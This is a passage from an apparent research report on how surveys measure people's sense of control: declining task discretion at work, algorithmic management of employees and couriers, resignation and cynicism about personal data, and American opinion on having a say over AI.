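The best long series on job control comes from Britain's Skills and Employment Survey. Employees rate how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and to what quality standards. Researchers score each answer from 1 to 4 ("a great deal"), average the four scores and round the result, counting a 4 as high task discretion. The share of employees with high task discretion fell from 62 percent in 1992 to 44 percent in 2012 and 34 percent in 2024, according to WISERD's *Who’s thriving, who’s struggling and who’s stuck at the kitchen table*, an article by the survey's researchers.

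The two thirds of British employees outside this group may still have some control over their work. Someone who answers "a great deal" once and "a fair amount" three times has considerable influence, but her average of 3.25 leaves her outside the group. Many small changes near the cutoff could also make the decline look larger than it was. Still, the figures come from random samples that answered the same questions face to face. The 32 percent response rate is a bigger concern than sampling error, which is only about two percentage points either way with 2,824 respondents in 2024.

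Results from the European Working Conditions Survey, which began in 1990, are more mixed. *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, by Eurofound, the EU agency that runs the survey, covers 36,644 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries. The index of "skills and discretion" has risen since 2010 because workers use their skills more and get more training, but over the same years they became less able to influence collective work processes and apply their own ideas. An analyst who looked only at the index would conclude that control had improved, a weakness the index shares with Karasek's combined score.

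Workers have also gained some control over their working time, while losing influence over what happens at work. Eurofound's *Trends in job quality* reports that the share of employees who can adapt their hours within certain limits rose from 16 percent in 2010 to 22 percent in 2024. The share of workers who can rarely or never take a break when they wish fell from 37 percent in 2005 to 29 percent.

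AI can't have caused most of the British decline in task discretion. Discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed level until 2012 and was falling again by 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. A more likely cause is the spread of targets, scripts and fixed procedures, which employers can impose on paper or with an ordinary database. The mix of jobs may also have changed, but that can't fully explain the decline, because discretion fell among both higher-skilled and lower-skilled workers between 2017 and 2024. Gallie and colleagues found particularly large falls in care and sales, where many women work. The pandemic and Brexit also disrupted work in those years.

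Employees may also have come to expect more. In 2024, 74 percent said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28 percent thought they had significant influence over decisions affecting their work. People who attend many such meetings may notice more often that the meetings change nothing. However, if rising expectations were the main cause, answers about breaks and working hours should have become more negative too, and in the European data they became more positive. Real changes in how employers organise work probably account for much of the decline.

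### Software that manages people

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor, rate or discipline work. Researchers introduced the term in 2015 to describe ride-hailing platforms (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025, *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*). The software need not involve AI. A rota program that follows a fixed rule, such as giving the late shift to whoever last turned one down, may affect workers in the same way as a system that learns from data. A worker may feel fully in control of her tools but have no say over the program that assigns her next task.

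Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026) uses the 2024 survey and finds that a program monitors the performance of 19 percent of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18 percent and determines the hours of 10 percent. These figures include employees who say a program does so only to "some extent". EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, uses the same survey but puts the share of affected workers at 42.3 percent. Eurofound's three figures add up to 47 percent, so the same definition would give 42.3 percent only if very few employees were subject to more than one of these practices. That is unlikely, because monitoring and task allocation are most common in the same sectors, so EPRS probably used a broader definition.

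*Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that software allocated work or shifts to 10 percent of the German workers and 20 percent of the Spanish workers in an earlier survey by the centre. Its newer survey, covering all 27 EU member states, estimated the share at about a quarter of workers, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*.

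Employers report much more algorithmic management than workers do. About eight in ten European companies use an automated tool to manage staff, according to OECD figures in *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI* (Desmarais, 2025). This doesn't contradict the lower figures from workers, because a company counts even if its only tool tracks the hours of a few drivers. Workers may also fail to recognise algorithmic management. If a program recommends who should work on Saturday and the supervisor passes the recommendation on, an employee may reasonably answer that her supervisor decides.

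### Less autonomy in some jobs

Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management report higher demands and more job strain, especially where software schedules their hours or monitors their performance. The association is weakest for automated task allocation. Monitoring also seems to make existing strain slightly more harmful. The results for job resources, which include autonomy, are mixed, so the evidence that these employees have less control is weaker than the evidence that they work under more pressure.

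Surveys that focus on heavily managed workplaces find a clearer loss of autonomy. FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024), from a foundation close to Europe's social democratic parties, surveyed more than 6,000 union members in four Nordic countries. In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 percent experienced at least one form of algorithmic management, and these workers reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. The survey is weak evidence about the average worker, since it covered only union members.

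The link between algorithmic management and job quality also seems to depend on the country. Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias (2026), in *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work*, found that some combinations of digital monitoring and algorithmic management are associated with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in central and eastern EU member states. They think labour market institutions protect workers elsewhere. Rediff (2025) reports that in case studies by the International Labour Organization and the European Commission, the technology did no significant harm to job quality in France and Italy, but job quality declined in India and South Africa.

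Managers and workers may also describe the same software differently. Social Europe's *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* presents a November 2025 survey of more than 700 British call-centre workers and interviews with union representatives from eight call centres. Software constantly records 81.3 percent of the agents in telecoms and finance, and typically also rates the sentiment of their calls. Managers and software developers usually tell staff that only the technical content of a call counts, but many of the representatives suspect that the software also penalises accents or tone of voice. Some workers have seen their scores drop without explanation.

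The managers' account implies that agents have more control over their scores than they think, while the representatives' account implies that agents can do little about a score that depends on how they speak. Asking more workers wouldn't settle this, because they can't see the scoring rules, and many managers apparently don't understand them well either. The representatives say that these scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40 percent. Workers felt less negative about the software where they could challenge a score and a manager could correct it.

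### Free hours and fixed prices

Platform work is a good test of whether workers' sense of control follows their actual control. Drivers and couriers often value being able to log on and off when they like, but the platform's software usually determines which jobs they are offered and how much each job pays. It may also suspend an account that gets too many bad ratings. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers all these kinds of automated decisions.

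In an invented example, a courier and a bus driver rate how much say they have at work from 1 ("none") to 4 ("a great deal"). The bus driver has a fixed rota, but her union negotiates pay and she gets a hearing if a passenger complains.

| How much say do you have over... | Courier | Bus driver |
|---|---|---|
| the hours you work? | 4 | 1 |
| what you earn? | 1 | 2 |
| which jobs or routes you get? | 1 | 1 |
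| whether you keep working after a complaint? | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 1.75 | 1.75 |

The courier has one of the freest jobs in the country in terms of hours, but no control over her pay. The average makes the two jobs look identical, although hardly anyone who had done both would agree. European surveys could easily overstate couriers' control over their work, because they ask about hours and many couriers are self-employed. Eurofound found that 76 percent of self-employed workers have complete control over their hours, compared with only 6 percent of employees.

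Even the courier's control over her hours depends on how much the platform pays per delivery. If she needs 120 euros a day, earns 6 euros per delivery and makes three deliveries an hour, she has to work for 6 hours and 40 minutes. If the platform cuts the rate to 5 euros, she has to work for 8 hours. Nobody has ordered her to work longer, so she can still truthfully say that she chooses her own hours.

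Workers can also have more control than the official rules give them. Riso and colleagues describe platform workers who fake their GPS location, turn down orders strategically or swap shifts informally. A courier who knows these tricks has some actual influence that she might not want to mention to an interviewer.

People who do platform work at a computer can also have freedom while being closely supervised. La Notizia's *Lavoro sulle piattaforme online* describes a 2026 study by Eurofound and the European Labour Authority of 3,830 online workers in 15 EU countries, mostly skilled freelancers such as programmers and translators. Forty-three percent were under the most intensive form of algorithmic management. Their situation differs from couriers', though, because almost half used platforms mainly to supplement other income and could presumably leave more easily.

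### Whether the software is the cause

Most of these studies compare different workers at one point in time, so low control among algorithmically managed workers may have other causes. Routine jobs are easier to supervise automatically than varied ones, and they already offered workers little control. Workers also choose between jobs. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, 38 percent of online platform workers aged 50 to 65 reported that the platform monitored their screens, compared with 57 percent of those aged 18 to 34. Eurofound suggests that older workers may use their experience and reputation to get less closely managed work. If so, some of the most heavily monitored workers are those with the fewest alternatives, and they might report low control under a human boss too.

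Studies that follow the same workers over time make it harder to attribute symptoms to fixed traits such as upbringing. Karasek followed 1,926 Swedish men between 1968 and 1974 and found that those whose jobs became more strained tended to develop more symptoms. Few comparable studies of algorithmic management exist.

Studying a single company before and after it introduces algorithmic management can also mislead, because job control may be falling anyway. For example, the share of workers with high discretion might fall from 40 to 28 percent in warehouses that install a task-allocation system, and from 40 to 33 percent in the same company's other warehouses. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the full 12-point fall to the software. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the software accounts for 5 of those points.

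Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consultation with workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. Three firms is a very small sample, and the result concerns how employers introduce a system rather than how its use affects workers' control. It is consistent with the differences between countries and with the call-centre workers' preference for scores that a manager can correct. The same software may take away a lot of control in one workplace and little in another, so a single effect size for algorithmic management would not be very informative.

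### Questions that would detect control by software

Surveys mostly ask how much influence workers have, or whether a program performs some management task. To find out whether software has taken over that influence, they would have to ask about particular decisions and what happens when a worker disagrees. The questions below are suggestions.

| Decision | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Assignment | Who or what usually decides which task you do next: you, your colleagues, a manager or a computer program? |
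| Refusal | Could you turn down a task without losing pay or getting worse tasks later? |
| Pay | Can the amount you earn for the same task change without your agreement? |
| Rating | Do you know what raises or lowers your score? |
| Correction | The last time a program got something wrong about your work, did anyone correct it? |
| Discipline | Could you lose shifts, your job or your account without a person reviewing the decision? |

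Every question needs a "don't know" option, and analysts shouldn't treat that answer as missing data, because a worker who doesn't know what lowers her score has little control over it, however free she feels. Where possible, researchers should also ask the employer which programs it uses and how often managers overrule them, since a supervisor who approves every recommendation leaves the decision to the software. Surveys should keep the older questions on task discretion, with the same wording, so that researchers can tell whether control declined faster after employers introduced the software than it had been declining since 1992.

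## Resignation about data and platforms

Companies use software to track customers as well as workers, but customers can supposedly refuse by declining a loyalty card, leaving a social network or unplugging a smart speaker. Most people say in surveys that they want control over their personal data, yet many trade it for a small discount or give it away. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. It matters for measuring felt influence because someone who looks only at behavior could conclude that people are happy with how little control they have.

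### Three explanations for the same click

Marketers usually explain the privacy paradox as a fair trade, in which people know that their data has value and think the service is worth it. Many academics have blamed ignorance, because people can't weigh harms they don't know about. A third explanation is resignation, meaning that people object to the collection but think they can't stop it. Three customers could tap "accept" in the same shopping app, and leave identical records, for these three different reasons. One wants the discount, one wrongly believes that the privacy policy forbids the shop to sell her data, and one expects the shop to get the data anyway.

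In *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (2015), Turow, Hennessy and Draper tried to tell these explanations apart with a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users. Ninety-one percent disagreed that a discount makes it fair for companies to collect information about them without their knowledge. Seventy-one percent rejected being monitored in return for free Wi-Fi, and 55 percent rejected letting a shop build a picture of them to improve its service. Only 4 percent accepted all three exchanges. On a looser definition, based on each person's average answer, 21 percent supported such trades.

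Yet 43 percent said they would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts. That is twice the share who supported such trades in principle, so some of those who accepted must have had a reason other than thinking the exchange was fair.

The evidence that people accept the discount out of ignorance is mixed. Sixty-five percent did not know that a website with a privacy policy may still share their information without permission. Acceptance fell to 33 percent when interviewers said the supermarket might infer from people's shopping whether they bought low-fat food, and to 19 percent when it might infer their ethnic background. Many people had apparently agreed without thinking about such inferences. But those who answered more of 13 factual questions correctly were more willing to take the discount, the opposite of what the ignorance explanation predicts.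 People may know that the law lets shops sell purchase records without having considered what their own groceries reveal.

### Wanting control and accepting that one has little

Turow and colleagues measured resignation by combining the answers to two statements, which they mixed with others so that respondents wouldn't notice the connection. Eighty-four percent agreed with the first, "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online." Sixty-five percent agreed with the second, that they had come to accept having little such control. The 58 percent who agreed with both counted as resigned.

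Turow and colleagues concluded that resignation is why many people appear to be trading their data. They pointed out that 57 percent of those who took the supermarket deal were resigned, while only 32 percent supported trades. But 58 percent of the whole sample was resigned, so resignation was no more common among those who took the deal than among everyone else. Overall, 43 percent of people took the deal. Rough calculations from the published percentages suggest that about two thirds of the 21 percent who supported trades took it, compared with about 42 percent of resigned people and 44 percent of people who were not resigned. Willingness to take the discounts had a correlation of 0.56 with support for trades and −0.01 with resignation.

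The 2015 survey shows that resignation was common, but not that it made people give up their data. A hypothetical loyalty card may also be a poor test of this, because shoppers can easily refuse one. Resignation could matter more where refusing means losing contact with friends or access to a bank.

#### The rise to 74 percent

Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) repeated the measure with 2,014 adults in 2022 for *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. Ninety-one percent now said they wanted control, 79 percent said they had little, and 74 percent said both. Turow describes a large increase in resignation in the Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data*.

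The increase of 16 points is uncertain, partly because the survey method changed. The first survey was by telephone, while 95 percent of respondents in the second answered online. The 2023 report also prints the second statement in two versions, "come to accept" in one place and "come to believe" in another. The difference matters for a measure of resignation because a person can believe that she has little control without accepting it. The share who agreed strongly that they had little control fell from 31 to 26 percent, while the share who simply agreed rose from 34 to 53 percent. People may have become more resigned, or they may choose milder answers online than by telephone.

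Both surveys also had low response rates, 10 percent in 2015 and 4.5 percent in 2022 (counting refusals to join the panel). People who guard their personal information may be especially likely to decline surveys, so the samples probably include too few of them. Facebook funded the 2022 survey with an unrestricted grant, though the results were unflattering to its industry.

In 2022, unlike in 2015, resigned people seem to have been more willing than others to give up data. Forty-seven percent of respondents accepted the supermarket's offer, and 81 percent of those who accepted were resigned. The same calculation as before implies that about 51 percent of resigned people accepted, compared with 34 percent of the others. This is better evidence for the resignation explanation than anything in the first survey, but it is still a correlation, and the offer was hypothetical.

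The word "resigned" also suggests more surrender than the two statements can show. In 2022, 74 percent counted as resigned, but only 46 percent agreed that it makes no difference whether they try to protect their data. At least 28 percent of the population therefore counted as resigned without agreeing that trying is pointless. Sixty-nine percent trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data. Many people apparently expect their efforts to protect their data to mostly fail but still take some precautions.

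#### Who is resigned

People with more money and education usually report more control over their lives, but they report less control over their data. In 2022, 82 percent of people earning at least $100,000 were resigned, compared with 65 percent of those earning $30,000 or less. The share was 84 percent among people with more than a bachelor's degree and 70 percent among those with a high school education or less. White Americans (78 percent) were more resigned than Black Americans (62 percent).

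One explanation is that educated people know more about how companies collect data and have correctly concluded that they have little control over it. In 2015, resignation rose with the number of factual questions people got right. The 2022 results support this explanation less clearly. Seventy-seven percent of respondents failed a 17-question test. About 74 percent of those who failed were resigned, compared with 77 percent of those who passed, though a comparison of finer score groups might show a larger difference. If people are often right that they have little control over their data, teaching them how data collection works might make them feel less in control without changing how much control they have.

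### Whether companies cultivate resignation

*The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) calls resignation a rational response to surveillance and argues that companies' routine practices encourage it. The companies benefit because people who think resistance is futile are less likely to resist.

Some practices would plausibly encourage resignation. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 25 days a year. Someone who tries and gives up learns that she can't keep up. In 2022, 73 percent of Americans said they didn't have time to keep up. Tools that promise control can also disappoint. Apple's privacy labels summarise what each app does with personal data, but a *Washington Post* check in 2021 found that some were inaccurate.

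A company can make people feel helpless without intending to. A long policy tires readers whether a lawyer wrote it to avoid lawsuits or a designer wanted them to give up. Only evidence about decisions inside companies, such as internal documents or testimony from designers, could establish intent. Surveys and experiments could test the weaker claim that companies' practices cause resignation.

In one such experiment, researchers would randomly give some users of an app a single button that refuses all tracking and others the usual series of menus, then ask both groups weeks later how much control they want and how much they think they have. If the menus made no difference, that would count against the claim. Changes in company policy offer another test. Apple now requires apps to get permission before they track people across other apps, so researchers could compare how resignation changed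 among iPhone users and among owners of other phones. Comparing changes would account for any initial difference in resignation between the two groups. Researchers would also need to check whether companies collected less data, because privacy settings can make people feel in control and disclose more.

Companies are unlikely to be the only cause of resignation. *Inequalities in Privacy Cynicism* (2024) describes five kinds of constraint on users: interpersonal, cultural, technological, economic and political. A parent whose child's football team organises everything through one messaging app is under pressure from other parents as well as from the app's owner. A weak privacy law could make her feel helpless even if every company she dealt with wrote clear policies.

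### Privacy cynicism

While Turow's group worked in the United States, researchers in Europe developed the related concept of privacy cynicism. Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini (2016) define it as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust towards how online services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. They see it as a way of coping, because people who use a service they distrust feel less uncomfortable if they decide that no precaution would have helped.

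They illustrated the idea with discussions among German internet users in 2014, including twelve focus groups with 96 participants in Berlin and Frankfurt. One participant thought covering one's digital tracks would require dropping out and living in the mountains. The researchers had expected cynicism mostly among people with few internet skills, but some experienced users were cynical because they knew how much work real protection would take. These discussions show how people justify giving up, but not how common this reasoning is.

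Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini (2020) then introduced a scale in *Data Capitalism and the User* and used it in a large German survey. Lutz and Hoffmann describe four dimensions of the concept in a later book chapter, *Privacy cynicism*. The examples below are paraphrases of the kind of belief involved, not items from the scale.

| Dimension | Example of the belief |
|---|---|
| Mistrust | Companies will use my data for their own benefit, whatever they promise. |
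| Uncertainty | I don't really know what happens to my data. |
| Powerlessness | I can't influence what companies do with it. |
| Resignation | There is no point in trying to protect it any more. |

These beliefs can lead to different behaviour. Someone who mistrusts a company has a reason to give it a false birthday, while someone who has given up does not. The 2020 study found that the dimensions relate differently to privacy concerns, skills and protective behaviour. Grant (2021), in a research summary also titled *Data Capitalism and the User*, reports that the German respondents did not consider protection entirely futile, much like the Americans two years later.

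#### Whether cynics protect themselves less

Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that cynicism weakens the link between privacy concern and self-protection, so that worried cynics do little more to protect themselves than cynics who aren't worried. *Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* supports the general idea that cynicism changes how people respond to privacy threats, and uses this to explain the privacy paradox. But in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026) found the opposite of the prediction among 1,398 American social media users. More concerned people did more to protect themselves from both other users and institutions, and this link was stronger among the more cynical.

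*Lower cynicism not higher literacy promotes protective behavior* (2025) found that less cynical people protect themselves more. This is compatible with Wang's result, because cynics can take fewer precautions at either level of worry even if worry makes a bigger difference among them. In an invented example, people who aren't cynical take five precautions on average if they are unworried and six if they are worried, while cynics take one and four. The 2025 study also found that people who knew more about privacy protected themselves less, which is another reason to doubt that ignorance is the main problem.

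Mistrust may help explain Wang's finding, since it could push worried people to act even when they expect little success. Wang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so the direction of cause is also unclear. Some people may have become cynical after years of adjusting settings to no effect.

The privacy paradox has become less puzzling as measurement has improved. Early studies often used general worry about privacy to predict specific behavior, such as whether people gave their real name online. Wang and colleagues review later work that matched the worry to the behavior more closely and mostly found that worried people do act differently. In one study that surveyed people three times, those who became more concerned also shared less. Masur and Ranzini, in *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, repeated three well-known studies of online privacy. Only 32.5 percent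 of the original effects replicated exactly, but 67.5 percent were significant and in the original direction.

*Insights From Panel Data* surveyed 928 people twice and found that they protected their privacy only rarely to occasionally, mostly by deleting or declining cookies. They thought the threat to their privacy was serious and had little confidence in their ability to deal with it.

In research on AI voice assistants, whether privacy concerns appear to affect behaviour depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Wang and colleagues cite one 2021 study in which privacy concerns were unrelated to people's intention to adopt an assistant, and another in which worried users disclosed no less than others. But in a third 2021 study, worried owners of smart speakers were more likely to switch the speaker off during private conversations and to delete its recordings. A company that counted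 only speaker owners would miss these precautions. All three studies predate the spread of chatbots, and people may tell chatbots far more than they tell a speaker.

### Telling contentment from surrender

Continuing to use a service or clicking "accept" is therefore weak evidence that people are content with it. A fall in expressed concern is also weak evidence, because people may worry less either when a company treats their data well or when they have stopped hoping that it will. To distinguish these cases, a survey must measure both whether people want control and whether they expect to have it.

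The two American surveys allow a rough version of this comparison. The table groups respondents by whether they agreed with each statement and shows each group's share in 2015, then in 2022. Only the resigned group's share was published directly, but the other three can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Agrees that they have little control | Does not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wants control | Resigned: 58% → 74% | Possibly content: 26% → 17% |
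| Does not say they want control | Possibly indifferent: 7% → 5% | 9% → 4% |

The share in the bottom row fell from 16 to 9 percent. It would have grown if Americans had simply stopped caring about their data. The change of survey mode may explain some of the drop, but these figures show no sign that people had become comfortable with losing control.

Nearly everyone agrees with the first statement, that they want control, so the resigned share mostly depends on the second. Acquiescence may also inflate that share, since people count as resigned by agreeing with both statements. And "come to accept" mixes what people expect with how they feel about it. It would be better to ask how much control people want over what companies learn about them and how much they expect to have a year from now, with the same answer options for both, from "none" to "complete". Researchers could then report the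 gap, which would distinguish people who want much more control than they expect from people who expect little but also want little.

A small gap between the control people want and the control they expect would still be ambiguous if people lower their wishes to fit their expectations. One of the German participants reported no longer thinking about the matter much. If such a person eventually told a survey that they didn't want control, their answer would look the same as that of someone who had never cared. Researchers could detect this only by following the same people over time and checking whether their wishes fell after their expectations did.

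Most other questions about felt influence don't measure how much influence people want. Responses to the American statement about having no say in government, for example, don't show whether people want more say, and a question about control over AI in daily life would have the same problem. Adding a question about how much say people want would leave the old series intact and help show whether those who report little influence mind.

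## Whether people feel they have a say over AI

Pew Research Center asks people both how much say they think they have over AI and whether they want more. The answers are hard to interpret because "control over AI" can mean control over AI in one's own life, over its use by institutions one depends on, or over its development and regulation. A woman might choose not to use chatbots, for example, but have no say in whether her hospital uses AI to read her scans and no influence over what AI companies build or how they are regulated.

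People also use the word "control" to mean humanity's control over AI. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 57 percent of adults rated AI's risks to society as high. When asked for their main reason, 17 percent of this group, or about one in ten of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. One man in his sixties expected society to be too slow to regulate it. He worried that nobody would be in control, which is different from feeling that he personally has no say.

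The table sorts the main questions from American surveys. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about healthcare in June 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes Pew's broader survey from February, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, one in late winter and one in summer. Quotation marks show exact wording.

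| What the question is about | Question or answer option | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| AI in one's own life | How much control do you have over whether AI is used in your life? | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |
| AI in one's own life | Would you like more control over how AI is used in your life? | Pew Research Center, June 2025 |
| Use by an institution | "how much of a say do you think you have" over a provider's use of AI in your care? | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
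| Use by an institution | "I'd like more say over whether artificial intelligence (AI) is used in my healthcare" | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
| Development and regulation | "How much confidence do you have in the U.S. government" to regulate AI effectively? | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
| Development and regulation | "How much confidence do you have in U.S. companies" to develop and use AI responsibly? | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 |
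| Development and regulation | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 |

None of the three questions on development and regulation asks how much influence the respondent has.

### Control over AI in daily life

In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that 57 percent of Americans thought they had not too much control, or none, over whether AI is used in their lives. Another 30 percent thought they had some, and 13 percent a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, 17 percent were comfortable with the amount they had, and 21 percent weren't sure.

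These percentages don't show how many people both lack control and want it. That share could be anywhere from 18 percent of adults (57 + 61 − 100) to 57 percent. Turow's privacy surveys avoided this problem by counting the people who agreed with both statements. The two Pew questions also differ slightly, since one is about whether AI is used and the other is about how. Someone may accept that her phone contains AI and want only to decide what it does with her messages.

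In August 2024, 55 percent had wanted more control, according to *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Both surveys interviewed more than 5,000 people, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the six-point rise. But two surveys are too few to show whether the rise was a brief reaction to the news or the start of a trend.

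People can expect to benefit from AI and still want more control over it. McClain and colleagues also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, drawn from authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Seventy-six percent of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Yet 57 percent of the experts wanted more control over its use in their lives, nearly the same share as among the public. The experts presumably know far better than the public where companies use AI, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their answer.

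It is less clear what ordinary respondents have in mind. When Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans for the first type of AI they think of, 29 percent named chatbots, far more than named any other technology. But chatbots are easy to avoid, and 51 percent of adults said they don't use them. If people had thought only of chatbots when they answered the 2025 question, far fewer than 57 percent should have reported a lack of control. Many were probably thinking of AI they encounter without asking for it, such as the summaries at the top of search results.

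Others may overestimate their control because they don't notice the AI around them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, says that people may not count navigation and recommendation systems when they estimate how often they interact with AI. Someone who believes they avoid AI may still rely on it for their news and their route to work.

### A say over a doctor's use of AI

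Pew asked more specific questions about healthcare. In June 2026, 3,488 adults rated how much say they had over whether a doctor or other healthcare provider uses AI in their care. Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, report that 53 percent said they had not too much say or none, 16 percent some, and 17 percent a great deal or quite a bit. Sixty-three percent wanted more say, and 21 percent were comfortable with what they had.

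Pew's two surveys can't show whether people feel less influence over AI in healthcare or in daily life. Fifty-three percent felt that they had little or no say in healthcare, and 57 percent felt that they had little or no control in daily life. But 14 percent answered "not sure" to the healthcare question, while the published answers to the 2025 question about daily life add up to 100 percent without anyone who was unsure. Among people who gave a definite answer about healthcare, about 62 percent (53 / 86) felt that they had little or no say. Pew also changed the wording from "control" in 2025 to "say" in the healthcare question.

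Most respondents didn't know of any use of AI in their own care when they judged how much say they had over it. Only 16 percent said a provider had ever used AI in their care, 37 percent said none had, and 46 percent weren't sure. People were about equally unsure at every level of education, but those with postgraduate degrees were more likely to report that AI had been used (25 percent, compared with 11 percent of those with a high school diploma or less). Even among those who knew AI had been used, only 22 percent thought they understood its use extremely or very well.

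Someone who answers "a great deal" may be assuming that their doctor would ask them first, while someone who answers "none" may have discovered afterwards that software had read their scan, or may expect hospitals not to ask. It would be more informative to ask people who know of a specific use of AI whether anyone told them beforehand and whether they could have refused.

Seventy-two percent of respondents thought it was extremely or very important for a provider to tell them when it uses AI. Eighty-one percent wanted to know if AI made a diagnosis or analysed a scan, and 56 percent wanted to know even if it only scheduled an appointment. But telling patients about AI doesn't give them a say in whether it is used. A hospital could put up a notice that software reads every scan and offer no alternative. Patients who had been unsure would then know that nobody had asked them, and they might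 feel they have less influence than before.

White adults were much more likely to report little or no say (60 percent) than Black (43 percent), Asian (42 percent) or Hispanic adults (40 percent). Uncertainty doesn't explain the gap, because Pew Research Center found that similar shares of all four groups, between 12 and 17 percent, weren't sure. It would be surprising if white patients had less say over their doctors' software, but they may expect more. That would fit the survey's finding that white adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to be told when AI is used for a diagnosis, a scan or lab results. White Americans were also more resigned about their personal data in 2022, and there too they may not have had less control than other groups.

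### Confidence in the people who make the rules

The available questions about the development and regulation of AI mostly measure confidence. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed 5,119 adults and found that 67 percent had not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up five points from August 2024. Fifty-nine percent had not too much or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024.

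Answers to the question about the government depend partly on who is in power. Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president between the two surveys. The share lacking confidence fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose by 20 points to 74 percent among Democrats, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Republicans make up about 45 percent of adults and Democrats 49 percent, so these shifts change the overall figure by roughly −4 and +10 points. The overall figure therefore rose by five points because Democrats moved further than Republicans, much as they do in general trust in government. The overall figure for companies held steady, but a smaller partisan split emerged. In 2026, 65 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans lacked confidence in companies, while the two groups had not differed meaningfully in 2024.

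Confidence also depends heavily on the question. In a spring 2025 Ipsos survey cited by Stanford HAI, 31 percent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In an international Pew survey that spring, 44 percent of Americans trusted it to regulate AI effectively. In Pew's February 2026 survey, only 5 percent had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in it, and another 20 percent had some.

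The United States had the lowest figure of the 30 countries in the Ipsos survey, where the average was 54 percent. Britain was also low, at 39 percent, while Singapore reached 81 percent and Indonesia 76 percent. People in these countries probably don't all use the answers in the same way. Even if they did, the ranking would show where people expect the government to handle AI well, not whether Singaporeans have more influence over AI policy than Americans, or think they do.

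The other Ipsos statements in Stanford HAI's charts are about understanding, excitement, nervousness, discrimination, data protection and disclosure, not about having a say. Elon University came closer in 2025, when it surveyed 1,005 Americans on how AI would affect "individual agency" by 2035. But respondents were predicting the effect on people in general, and someone who expects others to become dependent on AI may still feel independent herself.

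In one older question, Pew asks how well the people who design AI take the perspectives of different groups into account. This resembles measures of external political efficacy, but with AI designers in place of public officials. McClain and colleagues found that about four in ten adults thought designers did this well for white people, and a quarter or fewer thought so for Asian, Black or Hispanic people. About four in ten or more weren't sure. Pew first asked the question in 2021, so it has a reading from before the release of ChatGPT. A version about "people like you" would measure felt influence more directly, though a company could take people's views into account through market research without giving them any power over its decisions.

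### Strong opinions, unknown influence

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. In the first survey, 65 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 68 percent in the second, a difference within the margin of error. Concern was widespread in both surveys. In the second, 69 percent expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and 58 percent expected it to harm employment.

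Opinions on regulation may be weaker than these figures suggest. Only 1 percent of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure whether the government had done enough. But Stanford HAI cites a 2025 survey of all 50 states in which more than a third weren't sure whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough, and just 41 percent thought it would not go far enough. One question was about what the government has done and the other about what it will do, but some people who choose an answer in one survey would probably say in another that they don't know.

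Opposition to new data centres changed much more. The share of Americans who opposed building them in their own area rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. Opposition also rose by about 12 points among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys, so new respondents didn't cause the increase.

Annenberg didn't ask these people whether they thought their opposition would make a difference. Data centres would suit this question well, because each project needs a site and residents can pressure local officials. Researchers could ask people near a proposed site how much influence they expect to have over the decision, then record what happens to the project. A project can fail for other reasons, such as a lack of electricity, so its cancellation wouldn't prove that residents had stopped it. But comparing many sites could show whether people feel more influential where local opposition tends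 to succeed.

### What happens when the government uses AI

In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 60 percent of Americans said AI should play no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27 percent wanted it to have some role. These answers don't show how people would feel if the government used AI anyway. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this with an experiment in Britain.

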